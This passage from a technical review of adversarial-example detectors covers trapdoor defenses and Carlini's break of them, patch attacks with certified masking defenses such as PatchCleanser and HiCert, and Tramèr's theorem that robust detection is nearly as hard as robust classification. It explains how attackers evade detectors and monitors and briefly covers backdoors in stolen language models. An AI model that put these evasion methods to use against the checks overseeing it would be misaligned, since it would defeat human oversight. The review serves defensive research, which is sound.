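2. **The permutation.** Because f has learned to turn a 3 with the trigger into an 8, it is unusually easy to push 3s towards 8 by other means too. For each pair of classes, he ran ten steps of an attack on f alone and noted which target was easiest to reach. This needed no queries.
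3. **The pattern.** He used gradient descent to find a pattern that made his own copy of the system return the logits he had already seen. Each answer contains ten logits, so about 78 answers are enough for 784 unknown pixels, and he could reuse those from the first step.

Carlini trained 100 models with different secrets and recovered every part exactly in all of them. An attacker who knows the secret can treat the whole system as an ordinary classifier. On the models that Zhu and colleagues had released, with an L∞ budget of 0.25, 92% of targeted attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to zero. Zhu and colleagues, who had shared their code and commented on a draft, acknowledged that the attack worked. (Carlini wrote none of the attack code himself, and instead directed the language model GPT-4 to write it.)

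Returning only labels would block this form of the attack, but Carlini also built a version that sent no queries. He left it out of the main paper because it worked slightly less well. An attack without queries is possible because the attacker has f, whose weights were trained on the secret. Changing the secret requires retraining the classifier.

The original tests contained clear warning signs. Attacks reportedly succeeded less than 30% of the time with an L∞ budget of 2.0. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1.0 is enough to replace the image with any other. One attack also became less successful as its budget grew.

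### Whether an informed attacker still uses the trapdoor

The experiments support a limited version of the trapdoor idea. A standard attack on a trapdoored classifier will very probably produce an example that the detector recognises, even if the attack aims for high confidence or uses a substitute model. But trapdoors only make some adversarial examples easier to find. The others still exist, and an attacker can find them just by adding a term to the attack's loss that penalises similarity to the signature.

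Feature matching is another way to evade the detector. If an attacker can give an altered image the activations of an ordinary image from the target class, the altered image will be no more similar to the signature than the ordinary one is, no matter which neurons the defender compares or how many trapdoors there are. The defender could prevent this only by making such matches impossible within the perturbation budget, which is close to making the classifier robust. Shan and colleagues suggest that extra trapdoors might remove some natural adversarial examples, but their MNIST results show little sign of it.

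Work from 2025 and 2026 has used planted weaknesses against other kinds of attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch to a network during training, which absorbs any backdoor hidden in the data, then removes the branch. *Let Them Steal* (2026) uses decoys to misdirect people trying to copy a language model by querying it, and describes HoneypotNet (2025), which plants a backdoor that becomes active only in stolen copies. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* still repeats the original claims that trapdoors detect adversarial examples accurately.

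## Detecting adversarial patches

In a patch attack, the attacker changes only a small region of the image, but can change it as much as they like. The usual example is a printed sticker. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced patches that an attacker can print and place anywhere in a camera's view to make a classifier output a chosen label. The patches work across many scenes, so the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in the picture.

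Let P be a grid with 1 for each pixel inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let z be the patch's content. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − P) · x + P · z

The attacker chooses z freely and can usually place the patch anywhere. The constraint is the patch's size rather than a distance ε. Tests on ImageNet typically use a 32×32-pixel patch on a 224×224-pixel image, about 2% of its area.

Small patches can fool a classifier. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park et al., 2020) attacked an ordinary MNIST classifier with patches made separately for each image. A 4×4 patch produced the target label on 19% of images, a 6×6 patch on 45% and an 8×8 patch on 80%. When a 6×6 patch worked anywhere, it worked in an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions. Printed patches are less reliable, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that they do not fool classifiers consistently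 when the viewpoint shifts.

A patch attack defeats detectors that rely on perturbations being faint. Rounding colours or applying a small median filter does not remove a sticker. But the pixels outside the patch are unaltered, so if the defender covers the patch, the attacker has no influence on what remains. An L∞ attack has no such weakness, because it can change every pixel. (Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification does not cover patches, because it concerns changes limited by a distance.)

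### Looking for the patch

In 2018, Hayes proposed an early defense that uses a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss. A patch that forces a label tends to produce a dense cluster of large gradients. The defense finds and masks this cluster, then classifies the rest of the image. Naseer and colleagues' *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) looks instead for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and darkens the areas that contain them. Both methods repair the image instead of rejecting it, but they depend on the same kind of signal as a detector.

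That signal is also present in ordinary images. *Local Gradients Smoothing* points out that the saliency map of an unaltered photograph marks the real object, so masking that area can hide what the classifier needs. In Hayes's own test on 400 images, accuracy without an attack fell by 12%. *Jujutsu* (2021) similarly objects that fixed thresholds wrongly flag many ordinary images, because natural features can also exceed them.

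In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both defenses on ImageNet. They used BPDA to approximate the gradient of Hayes's masking step, and computed the gradient of local gradient smoothing directly. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Defense | Attack | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency masking | Ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
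| | Accounts for it | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Gradient smoothing | Ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| | Accounts for it | 14% | 5% | 3% |

The attacker in these tests could place patches only in the corners of the image, so an attacker who can place them anywhere could do at least as well.

### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) pastes the salient region of an image onto other images and checks whether their labels change. A patch designed to work on any scene should change them often. The pixels of a real banana explain why a classifier returns "banana", but a small banana pasted onto a photograph of a dog should rarely change the label.

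The method has four steps:

1. **Find the region.** Grad-CAM, a technique for explaining predictions, produces a heatmap of the areas that support the predicted class. SentiNet keeps the areas above 15% of the heatmap's peak. It also makes versions that leave out areas supporting other classes in the picture.
2. **Transplant it.** SentiNet pastes the region onto about 100 ordinary images and counts how many now get the suspicious label.
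3. **Run a control.** It replaces the region's content with random noise, pastes that onto the same images and records the classifier's average confidence. A large region can change labels just by hiding the object, and in that case the noise should lower the confidence too.
4. **Compare.** It rejects the input if the count and the confidence are both unusually high compared with those for ordinary images.

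Chou and colleagues tested their detector, SentiNet, on a patch by Brown and colleagues that makes classifiers return "toaster". The patch covered about a quarter of each image and fooled an ImageNet classifier on 338 of 400 images. SentiNet caught 333 of these, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. The researchers also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The patch fooled the undefended classifier in every frame. SentiNet caught it in 93.7% of them, but rejected 9.8% of the frames without a patch. Each check took about 2.5 seconds, which the researchers considered too slow for autonomous driving.

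They then tried to make patches that change the label without showing up in the heatmap. The attack minimised a weighted sum of the two objectives. At the best weight, about 10% of attempts achieved both. But this figure is an average over 40 patches, and an attacker can keep the best one and reuse it. The weighted sum may also have wasted some of the attack's effort, as it did against other detectors.

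SentiNet's more basic limitation is that it can recognise a patch only if the patch also fools the classifier on other images. An attacker who knows the scene can make a patch that works only in that scene. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that SentiNet may miss such patches, as well as patches made of several separate pieces. They also found that large, partly transparent patches could escape detection while still fooling the classifier 90% of the time.

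### Segmenting patches for object detectors

An object detector is a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, protect object detectors with a second network, a segmenter, which marks the pixels that belong to a patch. The system removes those pixels before the detector runs. To make the segmenter harder to fool, they also train it on attacks aimed at it.

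"Segment and Complete" reports better robustness than earlier defenses under strong adaptive attacks on the COCO and xView image datasets, with no loss of performance on unaltered images. The method also worked on patch shapes and attacks that were not in its training, and it made printed patches much less successful. But, as with other detector networks, the evidence that its patch segmenter is robust depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

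### A proof from sliding masks

The defender doesn't need to find the patch in order to cover it. They can slide a blank mask across the image, classify the image with the mask in each position, and see whether the labels agree. Let x_M be the image x with the area under mask M blanked out. The detector rejects x if

f(x_M) ≠ f(x) for any mask M

This gives certified detection for an image x with correct label y when two conditions hold:

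- **Covering:** wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it.
- **Agreement:** the classifier returns y for every masked version of the unaltered image.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch that changes the label, so f(x′) ≠ y. Some mask M hides the whole patch. The images x and x′ differ only under that mask, so x′_M and x_M are identical, and the classifier returns y for both. This disagrees with f(x′), so the detector rejects x′.

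The proof does not depend on how the attacker made the patch, so it holds against a perfect-knowledge attacker using any search method. The defender can check the agreement condition on labelled test images without running an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of these images that the classifier labels correctly and the proof covers.

A one-dimensional example shows how to choose the masks. Take an image 10 pixels wide, numbered 0 to 9, with a patch 2 pixels wide that can start anywhere from 0 to 8. Five masks, each 3 pixels wide, are enough:

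| Mask starts at | Pixels hidden | Patch starts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2–4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 4–6 | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 6–8 | 6, 7 |
| 7 | 7–9 | 7, 8 |

A mask of width m can fully cover a patch of width p at m − p + 1 starting positions, so neighbouring masks can start at most that many pixels apart, which is 2 here. If the masks started at 0, 3, 6 and 7, a patch on pixels 2 and 3 would straddle the first two masks, and no mask would hide all of it.

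For a square image and patch, using the same five mask positions horizontally and vertically gives 25 masks. Wider masks require fewer predictions, but each hides more of the object, so the predictions are less likely to agree.

### Minority Reports and PatchGuard++

McCoyd and colleagues' Minority Reports defense compares a classifier's predictions on masked copies of an image with one another. For a 5×5 patch, it slides a 7×7 mask one pixel at a time, so any patch is completely hidden at all nine mask positions in some 3×3 block. For each block and class, the defense drops the lowest of the nine confidence values and averages the rest. The block votes for a class if that average reaches a threshold τ, and abstains if no class does. The defense rejects the image if more than one class receives votes.

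An image is certified if every block votes for the correct class. Wherever the attacker puts a patch, at least one block is unaffected and still votes for that class, so the system either returns the correct label or rejects the image. If even one block abstains, the image is not certified, because that block could be the only one a patch leaves unaffected.

On CIFAR-10, a high threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy, counting false alarms as errors, and 43.8% certified accuracy. A lower threshold reduced clean accuracy to 78.8% but raised certified accuracy to 77.6%. McCoyd and colleagues trained the classifier on partly masked images, and the defense worked extremely poorly without that training.

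The method needs many predictions, one for each mask position. A 7×7 mask has 676 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. For a 32×32 patch on ImageNet, a mask 2 pixels wider than the patch would have 36,481. McCoyd and colleagues suggest moving the mask s pixels at a time and widening it to p + 3s, where p is the width of the patch. With s = 16, this takes only 100 predictions, but each mask is 80 pixels square and hides about 13% of the image.

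Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, reduce the cost by masking features instead of pixels. They use a network in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image, 33 pixels wide. A patch can therefore affect only a limited block of features. If each feature depends on r pixels in each direction and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, a mask that hides the whole block needs a width of

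w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where ⌈…⌉ means rounding up. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the mask is 8 features wide. The network computes the features once, and only the short final step runs again for each mask. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times cheaper than Minority Reports.

PatchGuard++ also ignores any masked prediction whose confidence is below a threshold τ. This prevents some false alarms, but certification then requires every masked prediction to be correct and confident.

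### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives published results for certified detection of a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collected the figures for the last three methods. PatchCensor and ViP use the plain agreement rule.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
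|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 62.9% | 28.0% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| Minority Reports, adapted | 75.5% | 56.3% |
| PatchCensor | 81.8% | 69.4% |
| ViP | 83.7% | 74.6% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from better classifiers. PatchGuard++ needs a network whose features each depend on only a small piece of the image, which limits accuracy even without an attack.

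Zhou and colleagues also propose a detector, HiCert, which can certify an image even if some masked versions get the wrong label. It rejects an input if any masked version gets a different label from the unmasked input, or if any masked prediction has confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies an image if all the wrong masked predictions have confidence below τ.

This works because one mask hides the patch. If the classifier returns the correct label for that masked image, it disagrees with the attacker's label. If it returns a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, because the masked image is the same as it was before the attack. The detector rejects the input in both cases.

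HiCert's certified accuracy is 82.4%, almost equal to the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 82.5%. But the certified figure includes images that the detector rejects even when they are unaltered. The table compares several rules on the same classifier. The false alarm rate is the share of correctly classified, unaltered images that the detector rejects.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Certified and accepted when unaltered | False alarms |
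|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| Plain agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

A detector that rejected every image would have a certified accuracy of 82.5%, the highest possible with this classifier. Robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting a clean image as a failure. The middle column is the relevant one by that standard, and plain agreement does best there.

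Some of HiCert's extra rejections are useful because they catch the classifier's mistakes on unaltered images. At τ = 0.8, HiCert accepted 6.1% of these mislabelled images, compared with 37.9% for plain agreement. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems should tolerate more false alarms to get more reliable answers.

An image without a certificate may still be safe, and McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of theirs were. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running a real patch attack against the plain agreement rule. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on almost every image the rule could not certify, so certified accuracy is close to the detector's actual robustness on that dataset. On GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, the attack succeeded on just over a quarter of the uncertified images.

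### Recovering the correct label

Certified recovery requires the system to return the correct label whatever the patch contains, which is harder than certified detection, where the system may reject a patched image. Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defense against patches, which was a recovery defense. It lets each pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of values each later activation could reach. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, no patch in that position can change the label. The defense repeats this check for every position. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, it certified 30.3% of images and had a clean accuracy of 47.8%.

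*PatchCleanser* (2021) uses pairs of masks to recover the correct label. When single masks produce different labels, the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which label is right. The system then adds a second mask to each masked image whose label differs from that of the unmasked image. A second mask should not change the label if the first one hides the patch. If the first mask misses the patch and leaves a wrong label, some second mask will hide the patch and restore the correct label. The system returns a label that stays the same under every second mask. This works for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks.

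Requiring agreement under every pair of masks is stricter than requiring it under every single mask, and it takes more predictions. Using 36 masks singly and in pairs takes 666 predictions, the number that *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports for PatchCleanser on GTSRB. With a 2.4% patch and ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images on one network and 4.8% on another. Training the networks on masked images raised this to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. These results come from a single training run per network and 2,000 of the 12,630 test images.

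Traffic signs are hard to mask because a small detail can determine their meaning. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, hiding parts of a 50 km/h sign made the classifier read it as 100 km/h. If a mask hides the only digit that distinguishes two signs, training cannot restore the information. A patch of the same size could also replace that digit.

Detection and recovery certificates normally apply to a clean test image. A deployed system receives an image that may already contain a patch, and it doesn't know the correct label. PatchCleanser can return the correct label for an image with a patch but can't certify it, because the predicted label changes when a mask hides the patch.

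*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tests for clean and patched inputs. If pairs of masks produce different labels, MRCert searches for one mask after which no two further masks change the label, and returns that label. It certifies the label if adding any three further masks also leaves it unchanged. On ImageNet, MRCert reached 35.1% certified accuracy on patched images, but the patch was only 16 pixels square, about 0.5% of the image.

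### What the certificates assume

The defender must choose a maximum patch size in advance, and the proof does not apply to larger patches. Defending against larger patches requires hiding more of each image. When Zhou and colleagues increased the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels, plain agreement's certified accuracy fell from 82.2% to 74.3% on GTSRB and from 71.7% to 69.3% on ImageNet. The 2% patches in these tests are far smaller than the toaster patch used to test SentiNet.

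The shape matters less, as long as the patch fits inside the assumed square. Chiang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged, so the proof covers smaller shapes within it. A pair of glasses, which other researchers have used to fool face recognition, would need a much wider mask. Two stickers far apart also break the covering condition, because no single mask hides both. A defender can detect two patches with pairs of masks, but recovery then requires sets of four.

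Against McCoyd and colleagues' defense, a patch either leaves the label correct or triggers an alarm. They call this an impossible bind for the attacker, but as Chen and colleagues' example of a self-driving car suggests, an attacker may want only to trigger the alarm, and could do so repeatedly with stickers on road signs. Certified recovery prevents this for the images it covers, but certified detection does not prevent it.

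## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Detectors were attractive largely because rejecting an altered image looked easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr proved in 2022 that, if computing time doesn't matter, the advantage is only a factor of two in the size of the change. Anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. The classifier needs no extra training data, but it may take impossibly long to label an image.

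### From a detector to a classifier

Let F be the whole system, classifier and detector together, so that F(x) is either a label or a rejection. Tramèr's new classifier, C, labels an input x′ in two steps:

1. Run F on x′. If F returns a label, return that label.
2. If F rejects x′, search the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that F accepts, and return its label. If F rejects them all, guess.

If F's robust accuracy with detection is 75% at ε, then C's robust accuracy is at least 75% at ε/2. C is also at least as accurate as F on clean inputs.

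To see why, take a clean image x with correct label y on which F is robust. F labels x correctly, and every input within ε of x gets either the label y or a rejection. An attacker now changes x to x′, at a distance of at most ε/2. If F accepts x′, the label must be y. If F rejects x′, the search in step 2 has something to find, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and F accepts it. The search may come across a different accepted input z first, but by the triangle inequality

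d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so z is also within ε of x, and F can only have labelled it y. C returns y in every case.

Suppose each image is a single number, ε = 2, and a cat is at 0. F labels inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 as cats and those above 2.1 as dogs, and rejects everything else. If an attacker moves the cat to 1, F rejects it. C then searches from 0 to 2, where the only inputs F accepts are labeled as cats. If the attacker moves the cat to 1.3, beyond the range of C's guarantee, C searches from 0.3 to 2.3 and could find either a cat or a dog.

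Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. A repetition code can encode 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the result is not a valid codeword, so the receiver can detect the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, which turns 100 back into 000 but wrongly turns 110 into 111. The code can therefore detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. In Tramèr's analogy, a clean image is a codeword and the attacker's perturbation is the noise.

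Some known limits on robust classifiers therefore apply to detectors at twice the distance. For example, Tsipras and colleagues proved that for certain tasks, a classifier with high accuracy on unaltered inputs cannot also be robust. (Tramèr writes that the limit carries over at half the distance, but his theorem gives twice.) *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) found a similar trade-off directly for problems with two classes. Abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unaltered inputs, no matter how the designer chooses when the classifier abstains.

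### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels x′ with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x′.

Suppose this detector accepts an altered image x′ with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x′, including the point halfway between x′ and the original x. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x.

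Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between the original and perturbed inputs, which may not exist when the distance is a count, like L₀. The three-bit repetition code, which sends each bit three times, is a counterexample. If ε is three flipped bits, ε/2 allows only one. The receiver can correct any one flip but can't detect the three flips that turn 000 into 111. Under L₂ and L∞ the halfway point always exists, so the proof holds.

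The classifier built from a detector keeps the detector's clean accuracy, but the detector built from a classifier can lose clean accuracy. It rejects any clean image if the classifier gives a different label to some input within ε/2 of it, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy would become a detector that labels only 60% of clean images correctly.

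Approximate versions of this detector are practical. One uses a certified classifier, which tries to prove that no change within ε/2 alters the label, and rejects any input for which the proof fails. The proof sometimes fails on robust images, so this version rejects more inputs than necessary. *Playing it Safe* (2019) trains a robust classifier and abstains on inputs too close to its decision boundary. Chen and colleagues use a similar test, searching with PGD for a nearby input with a different label.

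### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem lets reviewers check a claim about a detector without attacking the detector. They compare the claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε to the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy with detection, he used the lower bound that follows from its error rates.

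Miller and colleagues, for example, reported 75% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 detector against L₂ changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 6.7 on the 0–255 scale. The best classifier at the time had 30% robust accuracy against changes of that size.

The table shows this comparison for ten of the detectors.

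| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse (extra class) | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma (LID) | MNIST | L₂ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | L₂ 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L₂ 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L₂ 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L₂ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
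| Yin (one detector per class) | CIFAR-10 | L₂ 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Lee (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth (random noise) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu (feature squeezing) | ImageNet | L₂ 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu (noise and step counts) | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one Tramèr compared them with. The gap was at least 11 percentage points for nine of them, but only 7 for Feinman, 4 for Grosse and 2 for Yu. Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond the state of the art, which is too strong for those three.

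Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector with an adaptive attack. On MNIST, the detector missed at most 5% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%. But the attack's budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often turn a 7 into a genuine 1, which the detector can reject only if it also rejects other genuine 1s. The adaptive attack must have failed to find these changes.

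Better classifiers cannot remove this contradiction. If a 7 and a 1 are within 8.9 of each other, the image halfway between them is within 4.45 of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Some of the other gaps may have narrowed since Tramèr's comparison, which used classifiers from 2019 to 2021.

A claim that passes the check can still be wrong. The claim for Roth and colleagues' detector implied a robust accuracy of only 66%, well below the 79% that the best classifier achieved, so it passed. But Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded that detector completely by matching logits.

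### Certified detectors

Weak attacks can inflate test results, so Tramèr also compared two defenses whose robustness is certified without relying on attacks. One was a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues and the other was a classifier by Zhang and colleagues, both certified for L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10.

| Detector's budget ε | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
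| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures differ by at most two percentage points, as expected if detection is easier by only a factor of two in distance. The large advantage reported for most of the 14 detectors is absent here, which suggests that it came from weak attacks. At the same budget of 8/255, the detector's 37% is only 4 points above the classifier's 33%, so the option to reject inputs helped very little.

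Two pairs of numbers are limited evidence, and Tramèr considers the theorem less informative about certified defenses. Unlimited computation would certainly help those defenses, because a defender could certify any truly robust image by checking every allowed change to it.

### Whether extra computation could help

The theorem leaves open the possibility that someone builds a good detector but the resulting classifier is too slow to use. On CIFAR-10 with ε/2 = 4/255, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, so an exhaustive search would cover about 10²⁹³¹ images.

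Tramèr's classifier needs to find only one input that the detector accepts, though, and attackers routinely find such inputs by gradient descent. If gradient descent also worked on a robust detector, the classifier would be fast. Nobody has proved that gradient descent would work, and Tramèr thinks an efficient version of his construction is implausible.

His case against strong detection claims therefore also requires that slow computation on each input would not by itself produce a much more robust classifier. He argues that robust classification is limited by a shortage of data rather than computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in an artificial problem with Gaussian classes, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. Adversarially trained networks can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images,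 but they do much worse on new images. The construction uses a finished detector and no new data, so it would have to overcome this shortage by search alone.

Later evidence on the premise is mixed. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) reviews defenses that use extra computation on each input. Croce and colleagues (2022) tested several of these under adaptive attack, and none improved on ordinary defenses. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that language models resisted many kinds of attack better when they reasoned for longer, although others found that this gain can reverse if the attacker sees the reasoning. The premise still looks sound for small changes to images, but it may not hold for every kind of model.

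Robust accuracy also takes into account every allowed change, including changes that no attacker could find in a reasonable time. Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to build a classifier that attackers with limited computing time cannot fool, although adversarial examples for it exist. A detector might be secure in the same sense, and Tramèr's theorem would then imply nothing about classification. None of the detectors in his survey comes with an argument that it is secure in this sense.

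### Why patches are different

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which fails for patches. If one patch turns x into x′ and another turns x′ into z, then x and z may differ in two separate regions that no single patch of that size could cover. So the existence of a detector that withstands one patch doesn't imply that the correct label can be recovered.

The smallest number of fixed-size patches that could turn one image into another is a metric. With ε = 2 in this metric, the theorem shows that a detector robust to two patches yields a classifier robust to one. This matches the masking defenses, which use pairs of masks both to detect two patches and to recover from one.

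### Detection and mitigation

Tramèr's theorem does not account for computing time and applies only to small changes to an input. Gluch and colleagues study a setting in which both sides have limited resources and the attacker may send any input. The defender trains and publishes a model f, which the attacker studies before sending a batch of inputs.

- In **defense by detection**, the defender answers with f and can flag inputs as suspicious.
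- In **defense by mitigation**, the defender can collect more data and compute new answers after seeing the inputs.

Robust detection and robust classification must meet the same three conditions. The model must classify ordinary inputs accurately, the defense must rarely flag them, and an attacker must not be able to produce inputs that the model misclassifies and the defense fails to flag.

For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A defender who can detect adversarial inputs can return the classifier f's labels along with the flags, which counts as mitigation. Conversely, a defender who can mitigate can detect by computing a new label and flagging the input if f's label is different. The labels must differ when f is wrong and the new label is right, and they usually agree on ordinary inputs because both are usually right.

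This argument works only if each input has one correct label. A question put to a generative model may have many acceptable answers, so a difference between two answers does not show that either is wrong. Gluch and colleagues use this fact to construct an artificial task in which mitigation is possible and detection is not.

Each question in the task has a level k and includes a proof that whoever wrote it holds k digital signatures. A valid answer must prove possession of at least k + √k signatures, rounded down, and can serve as a question at the higher level. Half of the ordinary questions are encrypted in a way that hides their level but still lets the model compute an answer. Level k occurs with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so high levels are very rare.

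Each unencrypted training example supplies one signature, so a model trained on K examples can answer questions up to a level of roughly K. The attack and the mitigation then work as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a question at level 1, gives it to f and uses the answer as the next question. With K = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the level passes what f can handle after about 200 rounds.
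2. The attacker sends the first question that f gets wrong, in encrypted form. The defender cannot tell it from an ordinary easy question, so detection fails.
3. A defender who mitigates collects about 200 new signatures and adds them to those from training. This is enough to answer the question, because the attacker relied on f to reach that level and cannot go much further.

In this task, answering correctly is easier than detecting the attack. But the proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, and the result holds only if the attacker has much less data than the defender used in training. The task was designed to create this gap between the two defenses, and there is no evidence that photographs have a similar structure.

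Gluch and colleagues also prove more broadly that when one side has quadratically more computing power, such as a million operations against a thousand, every learnable classification task has either a defense or a transferable attack. A transferable attack consists of inputs that every weaker defender misclassifies and cannot distinguish from ordinary ones.

### Guarantees for classifiers that abstain

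Some theory also supports rejecting inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give a learning algorithm that takes labelled training examples and a set of unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen. It returns a classifier that rejects some inputs. They prove that this classifier makes few errors on the test inputs and rarely rejects ordinary ones, even if the attacker knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power.

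Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval of the number line and 0 outside it. The training examples have label 1 between 2 and 5, and label 0 below 1 and above 6. If a classifier must always answer, an attacker who sends a thousand inputs at 5.5 can make it err a thousand times. A classifier that abstains between 5 and 6 avoids these errors and still answers almost all ordinary inputs.

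The guarantee requires the defender to have the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a classifier, a setting called transductive learning. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved these inputs to be necessary. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this setting because it concerns systems that process each input separately.

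The correct rule must also belong to a class with a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. With VC dimension d and n examples, the error bound is on the order of √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, this is 1%. But the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. With a million weights and 50,000 images, √(d/n) is about 4.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

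Experiments support this concern. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *Two Heads are Better than One* that Goldwasser and colleagues' method performed poorly with deep networks under GMSA, an attack much more effective than AutoAttack against transductive defenses. In their experiments, a different way of combining transduction and rejection achieved significantly better robust accuracy under both attacks, but no comparable proof supports this result.

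*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proposes learning the balance between accuracy and abstention from data, and gives guarantees for the settings chosen this way. It also notes that researchers had little theoretical understanding of why defenses that abstain had done well in experiments.

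## What an imperfect detector is worth when attackers can try again

Robust accuracy with detection measures whether an undetected attack exists, and for most detectors one does. It does not measure how hard that attack is to find and use, which depends partly on things outside the detector, such as how many tries the attacker gets and what happens after a rejection.

### The arithmetic of retries

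Suppose each try has a chance p of getting a wrong label past the detector and a chance d of setting off an alarm. The remaining tries do neither, for example because the image keeps its correct label. If alarms have no consequences and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 95%.

Now suppose the first alarm ends the attacker's access. The attacker can continue only while tries neither succeed nor raise an alarm, so the chance of ever succeeding is

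p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p / (p + d)

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.9, this is 1.1%. The detector is the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the penalty.

The penalty works only if the attacker can't return with a new account. With 100 fresh accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, and 63 accounts are enough for an even chance. On average, a success takes 1/p = 100 tries and sets off d/p = 90 alarms. If each alarm costs the attacker an account worth $10, a success costs about $900. That would deter someone who wants to post one banned picture, but not someone who expects to steal $50,000.

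### Why real tries are not independent

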